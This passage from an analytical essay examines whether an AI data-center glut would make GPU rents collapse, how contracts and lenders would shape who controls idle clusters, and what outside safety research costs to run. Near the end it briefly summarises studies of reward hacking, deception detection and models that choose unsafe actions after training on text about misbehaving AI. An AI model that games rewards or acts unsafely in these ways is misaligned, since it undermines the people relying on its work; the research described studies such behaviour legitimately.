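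Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, is more hopeful than either of them. She says of the data centers that "it certainly will be worth something to someone in the longer term." That is very likely true of the buildings and their grid connections, but whether it is true of the GPUs depends on how soon someone uses them.

### An example: five years unused

Suppose a buyer gets some fiber and a GPU for a tenth of what they originally cost, and leaves both unused for five years.

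The fiber route cost a carrier $1 million, and the buyer pays $100,000 for the right to use it for 20 years. If the buyer leaves it unused for the first five years, the remaining 15 cost about $6,700 each. That is still 87% less than the $50,000 a year the buyer would have paid at full price over 20 years, not counting maintenance. The buyer can then light the fiber with the best equipment available.

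A buyer pays $4,000 for an H100 that cost $40,000 with its share of the server and network. Epoch AI has found that performance per chip improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. At that rate, a new chip would do about 10.5 times as much after five years. If it also cost $40,000, the H100's performance would cost about $3,800 new, so a five-year wait would cancel the entire discount.

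New chips may well cost more than that. If one cost $80,000, buying enough old H100s to match it would cost about half as much. But it would take 10.5 H100s, which would cost about $37,000 a year to run. A new chip that needed three times as much space and power as one H100 would cost about $10,500 a year to run, and the savings would make up the difference in price within a year and a half.

Storing the GPU in a rented rack for five years would cost nearly $16,000, four times what the buyer paid for it. A warehouse would be far cheaper, but the buyer would later have to find a powered building to run it in. Nvidia also dropped its V100 generation from new versions of its programming software eight years after launch. On that schedule, a chip stored for five years, starting three years after its launch, would come out just as support ended.

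A three-year delay, about as long as it took universities to set up FiberCo, would shrink the buyer's discount less, from 90% to 59%. By then, a new $40,000 chip would do about four times as much work as an H100, so matching the H100's performance with new hardware would cost about $9,800.

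## How cheap could surplus computing get?

Old chips lose value so quickly that a glut would help users most in its first few years. Rents in those years could fall far below the level needed to recover the chips' purchase price, because owners would already have spent that money.

### The lowest rent an owner would accept

An owner who paid $40,000 for an H100, including its share of the server and network, needs about 91 cents an hour on top of running costs to recover that money over five years, even if the GPU is never idle and the loan carries no interest. If rents fall to 50 cents an hour, the owner will lose money on the purchase whether or not they rent the GPU out. But if it costs 20 cents an hour to run, renting it out still earns them 30 cents an hour more than switching it off.

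The $40,000 matters when a company decides whether to buy a GPU, but once spent it is a sunk cost and doesn't affect whether to keep the GPU switched on. That depends on the running-cost floor, the lowest rent at which the owner still gains by keeping it on.

| Cost per H100-hour | In the owner's own building | In rented space |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Replacing failed GPUs | $0.04 | $0.04 |
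| Staff | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Space | Already paid for | $0.36 to $0.63 |
| Total | $0.18 | $0.54 to $0.81 |

The electricity figure is based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, and a power price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 16 cents, electricity would cost 22 cents per H100 per hour. The figure for failed GPUs is based on Zeoli's replacement rate of 0.82% a year and includes the full $40,000 for each replacement. That is too much for a single card, but the excess helps cover other parts that break. Staff costs are based on an assumed 20 people at $150,000 each for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

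Space is the most uncertain cost. Zeoli's figure of 36 cents is for an A100, which draws up to 400 watts, while an H100 draws up to 700. Data centers usually charge for space by the power they supply, so space for an H100 could cost as much as 63 cents.

*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* provides a rough check on the 18 cents in the table. If capital recovery is 87% of total cost over four years, a $40,000 H100 has capital costs of $1.14 an hour and other costs of about 17 cents an hour.

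A neocloud with a long lease owes its landlord the same amount whether or not the GPUs are running, so it too would accept any price above about 18 cents until the lease ended. The higher floor would apply to a buyer who had to move the GPUs to a new site. Some machines would therefore be worth running only where they already are.

In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rent would have to fall by 94% to reach 18 cents, and by 73 to 82% to reach the floor in rented space. The price of the New York–Los Angeles circuit fell by about 92% between 2000 and early 2002, so a drop of about that size has happened before.

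The gap is also wide for new chips. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) spreads the cost of building and equipping a data center over five years, which comes to $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt. A megawatt runs about 480 GB300s (Nvidia systems built around the B300 chip), based on SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 for 50 megawatts. The owner therefore needs to earn about $2.05 to $2.71 per GPU-hour to cover that cost, before paying for power, staff and interest. Electricity costs only about 17 cents per GPU-hour, or 27 cents if cooling and other overheads add 60%, as they do at the data-center company IREN.

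Owners would not necessarily cut prices to the floor immediately. A company that rents one customer a GPU for 30 cents has to expect its other customers to ask for the same price. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent without a long contract, usually keep their price fixed until too many machines are idle. Posted prices could therefore look normal early in a glut, even as more machines sat idle.

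### What would stop the fall

Lower rents would attract users who couldn't afford the old rents. How much demand would grow depends on its price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount at any price.

The operator described earlier had forecast too much growth and has 400,000 GPUs. Two years on, customers want 225,000 of them at the old rent if growth has slowed to 50% a year, or 144,000 if it has slowed to 20%. If the whole market is in the same position, the old rent was $2.95, and demand has a constant elasticity *e*, then the rent at which every GPU is rented out is $2.95 × (GPUs wanted at the old rent ÷ GPUs installed)^(1/*e*).

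| Price elasticity | Rent if demand grows 50% a year | Rent if demand grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.21 | $1.77 |
| 1 | $1.66 | $1.06 |
| 0.5 | $0.93 | $0.38 |

Rents fall a lot in most of these cases, but only the 38-cent case is below the floor in rented space. That case requires both a severe slowdown and customers who don't respond much to price.

Nobody knows how elastic demand is. Epoch AI argues that it depends on whether AI can replace other things companies pay for, especially labor. If it can, total spending on AI will rise as AI gets cheaper. The history of ordinary computers supports both possibilities. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on it rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash the share declined, although computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this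 was because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

November's token sales give a rough idea of how much demand responds to price. If the 39% price cut caused the whole 79% rise in use, the elasticity was about 1.2. If use would have grown by 10% anyway, it was about 1.0, so the cut added nothing to total spending. Ara Kharazian of the business-payments company Ramp says in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, partly because a cheap model is good enough for a lot of work. That is a bad sign for data-center owners who are counting on lower prices to fill their machines. Tokens are an imperfect guide to GPU rents, though, because better software can also reduce the GPU-hours each token needs.

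Older GPUs might find new users more easily than newer GPUs. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that long-running agents and large batches of tests can tolerate delays and run on whatever hardware is cheapest. On one open-weight model (a model anyone can download and run), a fully used A100 produced a million tokens for 12 cents, against 27 cents on the newer H100. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% in March to 90% in September, while the number listed rose by 13%. But rents rose by 20% over the same months, so lower prices can't have attracted the customers. Demand must have grown for some other reason, and it might not grow in a bust.

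If new demand stopped the fall, how long rents stayed low would depend on how fast that demand grew. In the 50% case, rents would return to their old level less than two years after the worst point, and in the 20% case, after nearly six years.

Owners with expensive electricity, rented space or old chips would switch their machines off first. That would leave fewer GPUs on the market and keep rents near the highest running cost among the machines still in use. But as soon as rents rose a little, some owners would switch machines back on, so rents would stay low until customers had taken up the spare machines or owners had scrapped them.

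Cancelled orders would eventually end the surplus, but slowly, because chips already on order would keep arriving. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Cancelling an order for 2028 would not reduce those shipments. Once demand caught up, new data centers would take a year or more to build, and rents could rise sharply before they opened.

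Something like this happened on a small scale in early 2026. Memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Demand was also growing fast, and customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. SemiAnalysis reported that by March they could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of contract. A user relying on cheap rents would have had a few months' warning at most.

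### H100 rents from 2023 to autumn 2026

The longest fall in GPU rents so far lasted about two years. These H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

| Period | Index of rental prices | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65 to $3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20 to $2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
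| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00 to $2.70 |

The index averages prices from many sellers and gives the most weight to hyperscalers, which tend to charge more. The contract column shows the middle half of prices reported in a survey of buyers and sellers. The index fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint of the contract range fell by 43%.

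Demand for GPUs held up and rents stopped falling in late 2025. With operators competing to fill spare GPUs, most people in the industry had expected rents to drop considerably further once Nvidia's much more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Even at the lowest point, the rent on a typical one-year contract was about $1.70 an hour, two to nine times the running-cost floor.

A single price can be misleading. On-demand H100s sold out in February 2026 and one-year contract prices were rising quickly, but the index hardly moved despite the shortage.

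Rents for completed deals then fluctuated. Ornn, a trading platform for computing, put the H100's rent at $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 on September 7, a 22% rise, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In mid-October an index of neocloud deals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents for newer chips rose much more. The H200 went from $4.56 on September 7 to $6.88 in late November, an increase of about 51%, and the B200 went from $6.75 to $9.52, about 41%. These increases are approximate because the start and end figures may come from different indexes.

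### The turn in November 2026

One-month figures from SemiAnalysis showed contract prices for the B300 and GB300 falling 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. The Chinese report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026) described the figures and the argument that followed. Ornn's index of completed deals also fell. Parekh reports that by the end of November the B300 was down 24% from mid-October, while the H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% from early November.

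SpaceX made the most visible cut, lowering its Blackwell GPU price for smaller customers from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Parekh says its big customers, Anthropic and Google, already pay about this much. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Google pays about $11.46, which is consistent with Parekh's claim, but that Anthropic pays only $5.27. Some of the difference may be due to Anthropic renting older chips.

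Anthropic is also reportedly not renewing its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. SpaceX has good reason to find tenants quickly, because most of its leases are short and many new Nvidia chips are due next year.

Brokers say some AI startups have rented more servers than they need and are quietly looking for someone to take them over, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Subletting alone is weak evidence of a glut, because SemiAnalysis had also heard of it during the spring shortage, when tenants could profit from high rents. It is stronger evidence when the tenants don't need the machines. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply.

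SemiAnalysis doesn't think demand has weakened. For most of 2026, buyers could hardly get a contract shorter than three years, because AI labs and hyperscalers had taken almost all the new chips on five-year contracts. Prices on the few short contracts were a poor measure of what GPUs were worth. More short-term capacity is now on the way. Nvidia is working with partners to open over 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out for short periods, and US export rules have left about 300 megawatts needing new tenants. A buyer can now book 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price.

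In the supply explanation, sellers have more to offer, customers are signing more deals, and rents have fallen to a level that suits both. If demand were falling, sellers would probably be cutting prices and still signing fewer deals. The supply explanation fits the evidence better for now, but it doesn't explain why startups are giving up servers. Anthropic's decision is also ambiguous, because the company might just be moving to newer chips. If spending on AI keeps slowing, a healthy increase in supply could become a surplus without any new mistake by the builders.

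In the last week of November, the hourly price of a B300 fell by 5.7%, but the price of a B200 rose by 4.7% and that of an H200 by 14.7%, according to EconoTimes. The B300 still cost $10.85 an hour, at least four times what an owner needs to repay a new data center over five years. By the definition used here, none of this compute is surplus yet.

Long contracts give some idea of where the industry expects rents to go. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave was charging about $40 million a year per megawatt for commitments of three to six months. IREN earned just over $20 million on three-year contracts and $9.7 million on its five-year contract with Microsoft, which is about what the site costs to build. The contracts involve different chips, dates and customers, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. But an owner who expected today's short-term rents to last would have little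 reason to sign a five-year contract for a quarter as much.

Ornn Data estimated in late summer that the price of an H100 in the fourth and fifth years of a contract was 47% of the one-month price. At 47% of the November rent, the price would be about $1.39, still well above the running-cost floor. Ornn's figure is an estimate, not an offer that a customer could accept.

### Small clusters and large ones

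In response to the November figures, Elon Musk said there were now two markets. He said clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting significantly more expensive. SpaceX's average rent per GPU was still going up, he said (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

Musk gave no prices for the large clusters, and because he rents out computing capacity, he benefits if people believe rents are rising. But his claim that small clusters are getting cheaper matches SpaceX's own price cuts. A plausible reason for the difference is that a big training run can't use several small clusters in different places, while customers who need only a few GPUs can shop around.

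SpaceX is also looking for GPUs to rent. Musk said it urgently needed GB300s to run its Grok models, so that the GPUs it had kept for itself at its Colossus 2 data center could be used only for training. He wanted only machines that were already switched on, 凤凰网 reports. Much of the new supply won't be available until 2027, which may be why a company can cut the rents it charges for next year and still be short of computing today.

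Small is relative here. At $11 an hour, 5,000 Blackwells would cost about $40 million a month.

The premium for large clusters would probably disappear if spending on training fell. If labs stopped renting whole clusters, owners would divide them among smaller customers, and the extra supply would push small-cluster rents down further.

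## Who would end up controlling the surplus?

Who uses an idle cluster next depends largely on what its tenant, its owner and the owner's lenders have agreed.

### What a tenant can do with spare GPUs

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), meaning that customers owe rent for the capacity it provides whether or not they use it. A customer with too many GPUs therefore can't save money by leaving them idle, and if its contract allows subletting, it gains from almost any price a subtenant will pay. Where the rent includes electricity, that price could be below the 18-cent running-cost floor, because the neocloud would be paying for the power.

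SpaceX has made a stricter promise. Another company is buying $43 billion of Nvidia chips and will lease them to SpaceX for five years. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) calls this a "hell-or-high-water" lease, and SpaceX reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. The lenders worry that SpaceX might send some of the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

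Take-or-pay has limits. OpenAI can cancel a CoreWeave order if events outside CoreWeave's control delay it by 30 days. CoreWeave's long contracts also last only four or five years, while its building leases last 12 to 15. In Bisnow's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives*, data-center lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0" because of this mismatch. He especially worries that many of their largest customers are hyperscalers, which need the extra GPUs only until their own data centers open. In a slump, a hyperscaler could let those rentals lapse and keep its own machines busy, leaving the neocloud's machines idle.

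### From default to a new user

Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan, a separate subsidiary borrows the money, buys the equipment and collects the customers' payments. The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including the customer contracts and bank accounts. They also have first claim on the subsidiary's shares, so after a default they could take over the whole subsidiary and leave the GPUs where they are.

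If a big customer stops paying and the breach is serious enough to end the contract, a "cash trap" keeps the subsidiary's spare cash from reaching CoreWeave. CoreWeave has guaranteed the loan, so it must cover any shortfall from its other income. That could be difficult, because at the end of September it had almost $11 billion of principal to repay in 2027, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*).

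CoreWeave could offer the GPUs to someone else at a lower rent, but the loan payments wouldn't fall to match. The terms of another of its loans explicitly keep the repayment schedule the same if CoreWeave cuts a customer's price, unless the lenders agree to change it. Lenders therefore have some influence over how quickly a neocloud can cut its rents.

If CoreWeave couldn't pay either, the lenders could look for a new tenant themselves. xAI's lenders negotiated this right in 2025 on a $5 billion loan. After a default, they can take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that lenders would want to do this. A large cluster needs constant repairs, and much of its value depends on keeping the engineers who know its quirks.

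A neocloud can also go bankrupt without its machines falling idle. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, reportedly backed by contracts with Meta, is mostly non-recourse (CoreWeave, 2026), so the lenders can generally claim only what the borrowing subsidiary owns. If the parent failed, a cash trap would hold Meta's payments in the subsidiary, and Meta could go on using the GPUs as long as someone kept them running. An expert interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) said that a failed neocloud's assets would probably get a new owner and a new price.

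Bankruptcy usually stops lenders from seizing equipment while a court supervises a reorganization or sale. At the rate of chip improvement given earlier, an old GPU loses almost 40% of its value relative to new ones during a year in court. In an American bankruptcy auction, a lender can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so an outsider has to offer more than the lender thinks the machines are worth.

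The bitcoin miner Poolin is a small example. It filed for bankruptcy in 2026 and arranged an opening bid of $52 million for its Texas operations, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11*. The bid was $15 million for one site with its power rights and equipment, and $37 million for the power rights and equipment at another. Other bidders could offer more for either or both.

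In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects AI bankruptcies to look similar, with most of the value in sites that already have power. He thinks the buyers will be companies with good credit that own their power supply. Such a buyer might want the site for new chips and sell the old chips separately, which could benefit anyone who has somewhere to put them.

None of this has happened to CoreWeave. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in August the company said its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" and had $104 billion of orders. CoreWeave says it is meeting its loan conditions, and it has disclosed no cash trap.

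### Who could wait and who would have to sell

Hyperscalers could wait longest because they have income from other businesses and can move spare GPUs to their own AI products, advertising systems or research. They could also afford to keep machines off the market to protect the rents their other customers pay, but this works only if the other large owners do the same.

Neoclouds with loan payments due would have to take whatever rent they could get. Some are safe while their current contracts last. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Lambda, a smaller neocloud, got an investment-grade rating on a $1 billion loan in October because it had commitments from two customers with good credit. One of CoreWeave's newer loans, by contrast, lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average only three. Repaying what is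 still owed after those contracts end depends on what someone will pay for used GPUs, so a glut would hurt the lenders on this loan much sooner than Lambda's.

Elon Musk expects most of the 200 or more neoclouds to disappear in "guppy-level death and consolidation", Feeley reports. Musk also says that debt markets have almost stopped lending to companies with no substantial income outside AI data centers. SpaceX has such income and could be one of the buyers, so Musk has an interest in making neoclouds look weak. But his description of the debt market is plausible. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9% in late November, compared with a reported 7 to 7.5% for its next loan backed by a Meta contract.

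Nvidia could end up with a lot of the unused capacity. It has promised to pay for up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much larger figure for its support of the whole sector. These promises would help neoclouds avoid having to accept whatever price buyers offer. Nvidia could use the machines for its own research or rent them out, but it might prefer to leave some idle because cheap old GPUs would compete with the new ones it sells.

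### How much computing the labs use

Frontier labs had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That share is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide.

| User | H100 equivalents | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | 6% or more |
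| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |
| Google's and Meta's AI labs | About 2.4 million | 15% |
| Everyone else | About 10 million | 64% |

The last row includes smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and the systems Google and Meta use to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative. If new chips take longer to install than it assumes, only about 12 million were operating and OpenAI's share was 14%. Epoch AI is fairly confident that the five labs together had less than half.

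If OpenAI and Anthropic had halved their use, they would have freed about 8% of the world's capacity. If everyone else had cut their use by a quarter, they would have freed twice as much, or almost as many machines as the two labs had in total. The labs could then have taken over the spare machines and nearly doubled in size. But if the labs' own cuts had caused the glut, they would hardly have been looking for more GPUs, and other users would have had a better chance of getting the machines.

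The two labs' share is probably higher now. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world total was tripling. Epoch AI calculates that if both labs grew at OpenAI's rate and the world total kept tripling, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If both labs then halved their use, they would free 40% of the world's AI compute.

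### Would strong labs buy cheaply?

Transformer argues that investors or AI companies with enough money and conviction could buy computing "at cents on the dollar" after a crash, and perhaps speed up their research. The buyers of bankrupt telecom networks paid similar prices, and most were large companies.

Something similar has already happened without a default. In 2026 xAI rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which was growing faster, for up to $15 billion a year. In a glut, a fast-growing lab could presumably rent another lab's machines for much less.

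Commenters on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* discussed the same possibility in April 2025. The essay argues that a crash would weaken the labs and give campaigners a chance to restrict them. Vladimir Nesov replied that labs can cut their spending much faster than data centers can pay for themselves, so an oversupply would mostly hurt the cloud companies, and cheap computing "might be a wash for AI companies". He thought a lab was more likely to suffer from losing the support of the technology giants that fund it.

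Remmelt, who wrote the essay, called this a solid point that he had forgotten to consider. Computing made up over half of the labs' costs, so if its price fell toward the cost of electricity and operations, they could stop expensive training, serve their remaining customers cheaply and wait for investors to return. He also worried that the researchers still working would use the cheap machines to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Another commenter, Knight Lee, expected that other companies would buy any labs that failed and that people would keep using AI.

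Nesov's argument works best for labs that can rent at the new price. Many can't, because they have years left on contracts they signed during the 2026 shortage. If a lab has agreed to pay $3 an hour for each of 100,000 GPUs, it owes about $2.6 billion a year. If the market rent then falls to $1, a new competitor could rent the same number for under $0.9 billion a year. The lab would pay about $1.75 billion a year more than that competitor until its contract ended or the neocloud agreed to change it, and it would benefit from the lower price only on additional machines.

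Labs would also need cash when investors had become cautious. Remmelt had suggested that OpenAI could survive on the $40 billion investors had just promised it, but a commenter called eggsyntax pointed out that venture investors usually pay in stages and can often change their minds. Another commenter, Polar, described a self-reinforcing slump in which models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, labs cut costs, and the models improve even more slowly. Transformer likewise warns that a crash could deter enough investors to delay AI progress overall.

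Google, Meta and Microsoft look more likely than OpenAI or Anthropic to end up controlling the surplus. Their other businesses bring in cash, and they would have much more of it to spend if they stopped building data centers. But they may have plenty of idle GPUs of their own, in which case they would have little reason to buy a bankrupt neocloud's machines, except to get the power supply or to keep the machines away from competitors.

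### Why small buyers would mostly rent

A low price per GPU doesn't help a university group if the seller wants to sell a whole site. Even Poolin's smaller lot had an opening price of $15 million. A dealer might break up a larger cluster, but the buyer would still need somewhere to run the machines. Most neoclouds use liquid-cooled racks of over 100 kilowatts each, according to Activant Capital, and an ordinary university server room may have neither the pipes nor the power. Electricity for one 100-kilowatt rack would cost about $70,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older H100 servers are often air-cooled and easier to house, but eight H100s still draw about 11 kilowatts.

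The buyer may also have to arrange repairs, spare parts, software licenses and technical support. CoreWeave owed $358 million for software licenses at the end of March 2026. A small owner can't spread the cost of staff over thousands of GPUs as a large one can.

Suppose a group buys 64 H100s for $4,000 each, a tenth of their original cost, and keeps them in rented space. Power, repairs and space cost 51 to 78 cents per GPU-hour, by the earlier estimates. One engineer at $150,000 a year adds 27 cents, compared with 3 cents for staff at a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Spreading the purchase over three years adds 15 cents. The total is $0.93 to $1.20 per GPU-hour if the GPUs are never idle, but roughly $3 to $4 per GPU-hour of use if the group uses them only 30% of the time.

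In the earlier example of a severe slowdown, rents fell to $1.06 at an elasticity of 1. A group that rented at that price would pay only for the hours it used and could move to newer chips when they became cheaper. Buying would make sense mainly for a group that could keep its GPUs busy almost all the time, or that already had space, power and staff.

Owning GPUs does protect a group if rental prices recover, as they did in early 2026, or if its provider closes. Genesis Cloud, a Munich neocloud with 24 employees that began renting out H100s in late 2023, has apparently shut down, according to Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*. A group that rents from a struggling neocloud should keep copies of its data and models elsewhere.

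## How far does a lack of computing hold back safety research outside the labs?

Some safety research needs no GPUs, and some needs more than most university groups could pay for even if rental prices fell by two thirds. How much a surplus would help depends on which experiments researchers want to run and what else they are short of.

### Computing needs by kind of research

Theorists define ideas such as deception precisely and prove what follows from the definitions. A laptop is usually enough for this work. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) puts theoretical work at the low end of computing needs.

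Other researchers test a lab's model by sending it questions through an interface, and the lab bills them by the token. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple grid games, some of which reward unsafe behavior, and averaged the results over 100 episodes. Assuming 20,000 tokens per episode and $5 per million tokens, testing one model in one game would cost $10. Testing agents that work for hours would cost far more. Cheaper GPUs would help these researchers only if the lab passed on the savings.

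Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internals, so those outside the labs use open-weight models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to explain another model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text. The training took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 H200-hours for one with 70 billion. Renting the GPUs at late-November prices would cost about $30 for the smaller model and $620 for the larger.

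Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the answers researchers want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *AVCORP* (2026) used both methods to train an 8B model to detect deception. Fine-tuning took 20 to 24 minutes on one H100. Reinforcement learning took 25 to 34 hours, largely because the model generated 16 answers to every prompt.

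The amount of computing needed for reinforcement learning varies widely. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trained models to recover when their reasoning turned unsafe, needed about 150 H100-hours per run for models with 7B to 8B parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used 256 H100s for about 44 hours in each of six runs on a 32B model. That paper is about writing code, but a safety experiment of the same size would need similar computing.

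Training a model from scratch takes even more computing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI learns to behave badly. Researchers from the nonprofit Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9B-parameter models on the same general text but different material about AI, then asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The standard model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. This rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text showed AI misbehaving, and fell to 9% when the added text showed AI behaving well. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours.

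The table shows the cost of a single run at November's H100 rent of $2.95 an hour and at $1.06 an hour, the rent in one of the earlier examples of a severe slowdown.

| Kind of research | H100-hours | Time on four H100s | Cost at $2.95 | Cost at $1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost none | – | – | – |
| Testing through a paid interface | None rented directly | – | Billed by the token | Billed by the token |
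| Studying the internals of an 8B model | 10 | 2.5 hours | $30 | $11 |
| Fine-tuning an 8B model | 0.4 | 6 minutes | $1 | $0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B to 8B | 150 | 38 hours | $440 | $160 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 11,300 | 117 days | $33,000 | $12,000 |
| Training a 6.9B model from scratch | 20,000 | 7 months | $59,000 | $21,000 |

The times are right only if the work divides evenly and the model fits on four GPUs, which is doubtful for the 32B model. The two largest jobs also need a connected cluster, which could cost more per GPU than a few separate machines.

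A project usually needs many runs, but the total computing time can still be modest. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. All its experiments, including pilots, took about 242 GPU-hours, mostly on a workstation-class chip. Even at the H100 rental rate, that would cost about $710.

The most expensive experiments can also make later ones cheaper. Tice and colleagues found that adding the text about well-behaved AI only during the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. Another group could therefore start from someone else's nearly finished model and use roughly 2,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $6,000.

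### How much computing academics have and use

The main studies of this question cover AI researchers in general. Many safety researchers outside the labs work in the same university departments and use the same machines, so the results probably apply to them too, at least roughly.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted mostly in June 2022. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a contact list of about 31,000 people. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project for 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing and 51% for unique data. If a project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth said they would first buy computing.

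Respondents were also more likely to reject or abandon a project because they lacked data or people than because they lacked computing. Still, in the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Heavy users were the exception. The more computing respondents had used on their most demanding project, the more they worried about having enough in future, and heavy users at universities worried most. Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users might be the quickest to take up any new computing, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

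Most people answered the survey about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models have since become a main subject of safety research, so the heavy-use group is probably a bigger part of the field today.

A smaller survey found more frustration. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues questioned 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent said the wait for a GPU could last two or three days. The researchers recruited people by word of mouth and on social media, so dissatisfied academics may have been more likely to answer. Allen and Taufer still cited the survey in November 2026, which suggests newer figures are scarce.

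In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing and used machines provided by their universities. Lower rental prices wouldn't directly help these researchers unless someone also gave them money to spend. Many of the experiments in the table cost less than a conference trip, so small projects may be held back more by waiting in a queue or getting permission to spend a few hundred dollars than by the price of a GPU-hour.

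Published papers also suggest modest use of computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 foundation-model papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters.

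However, only 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the number the first author gave them. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% fewer. Some had not counted experiments that didn't make it into the final paper. The true median could therefore be higher than four.

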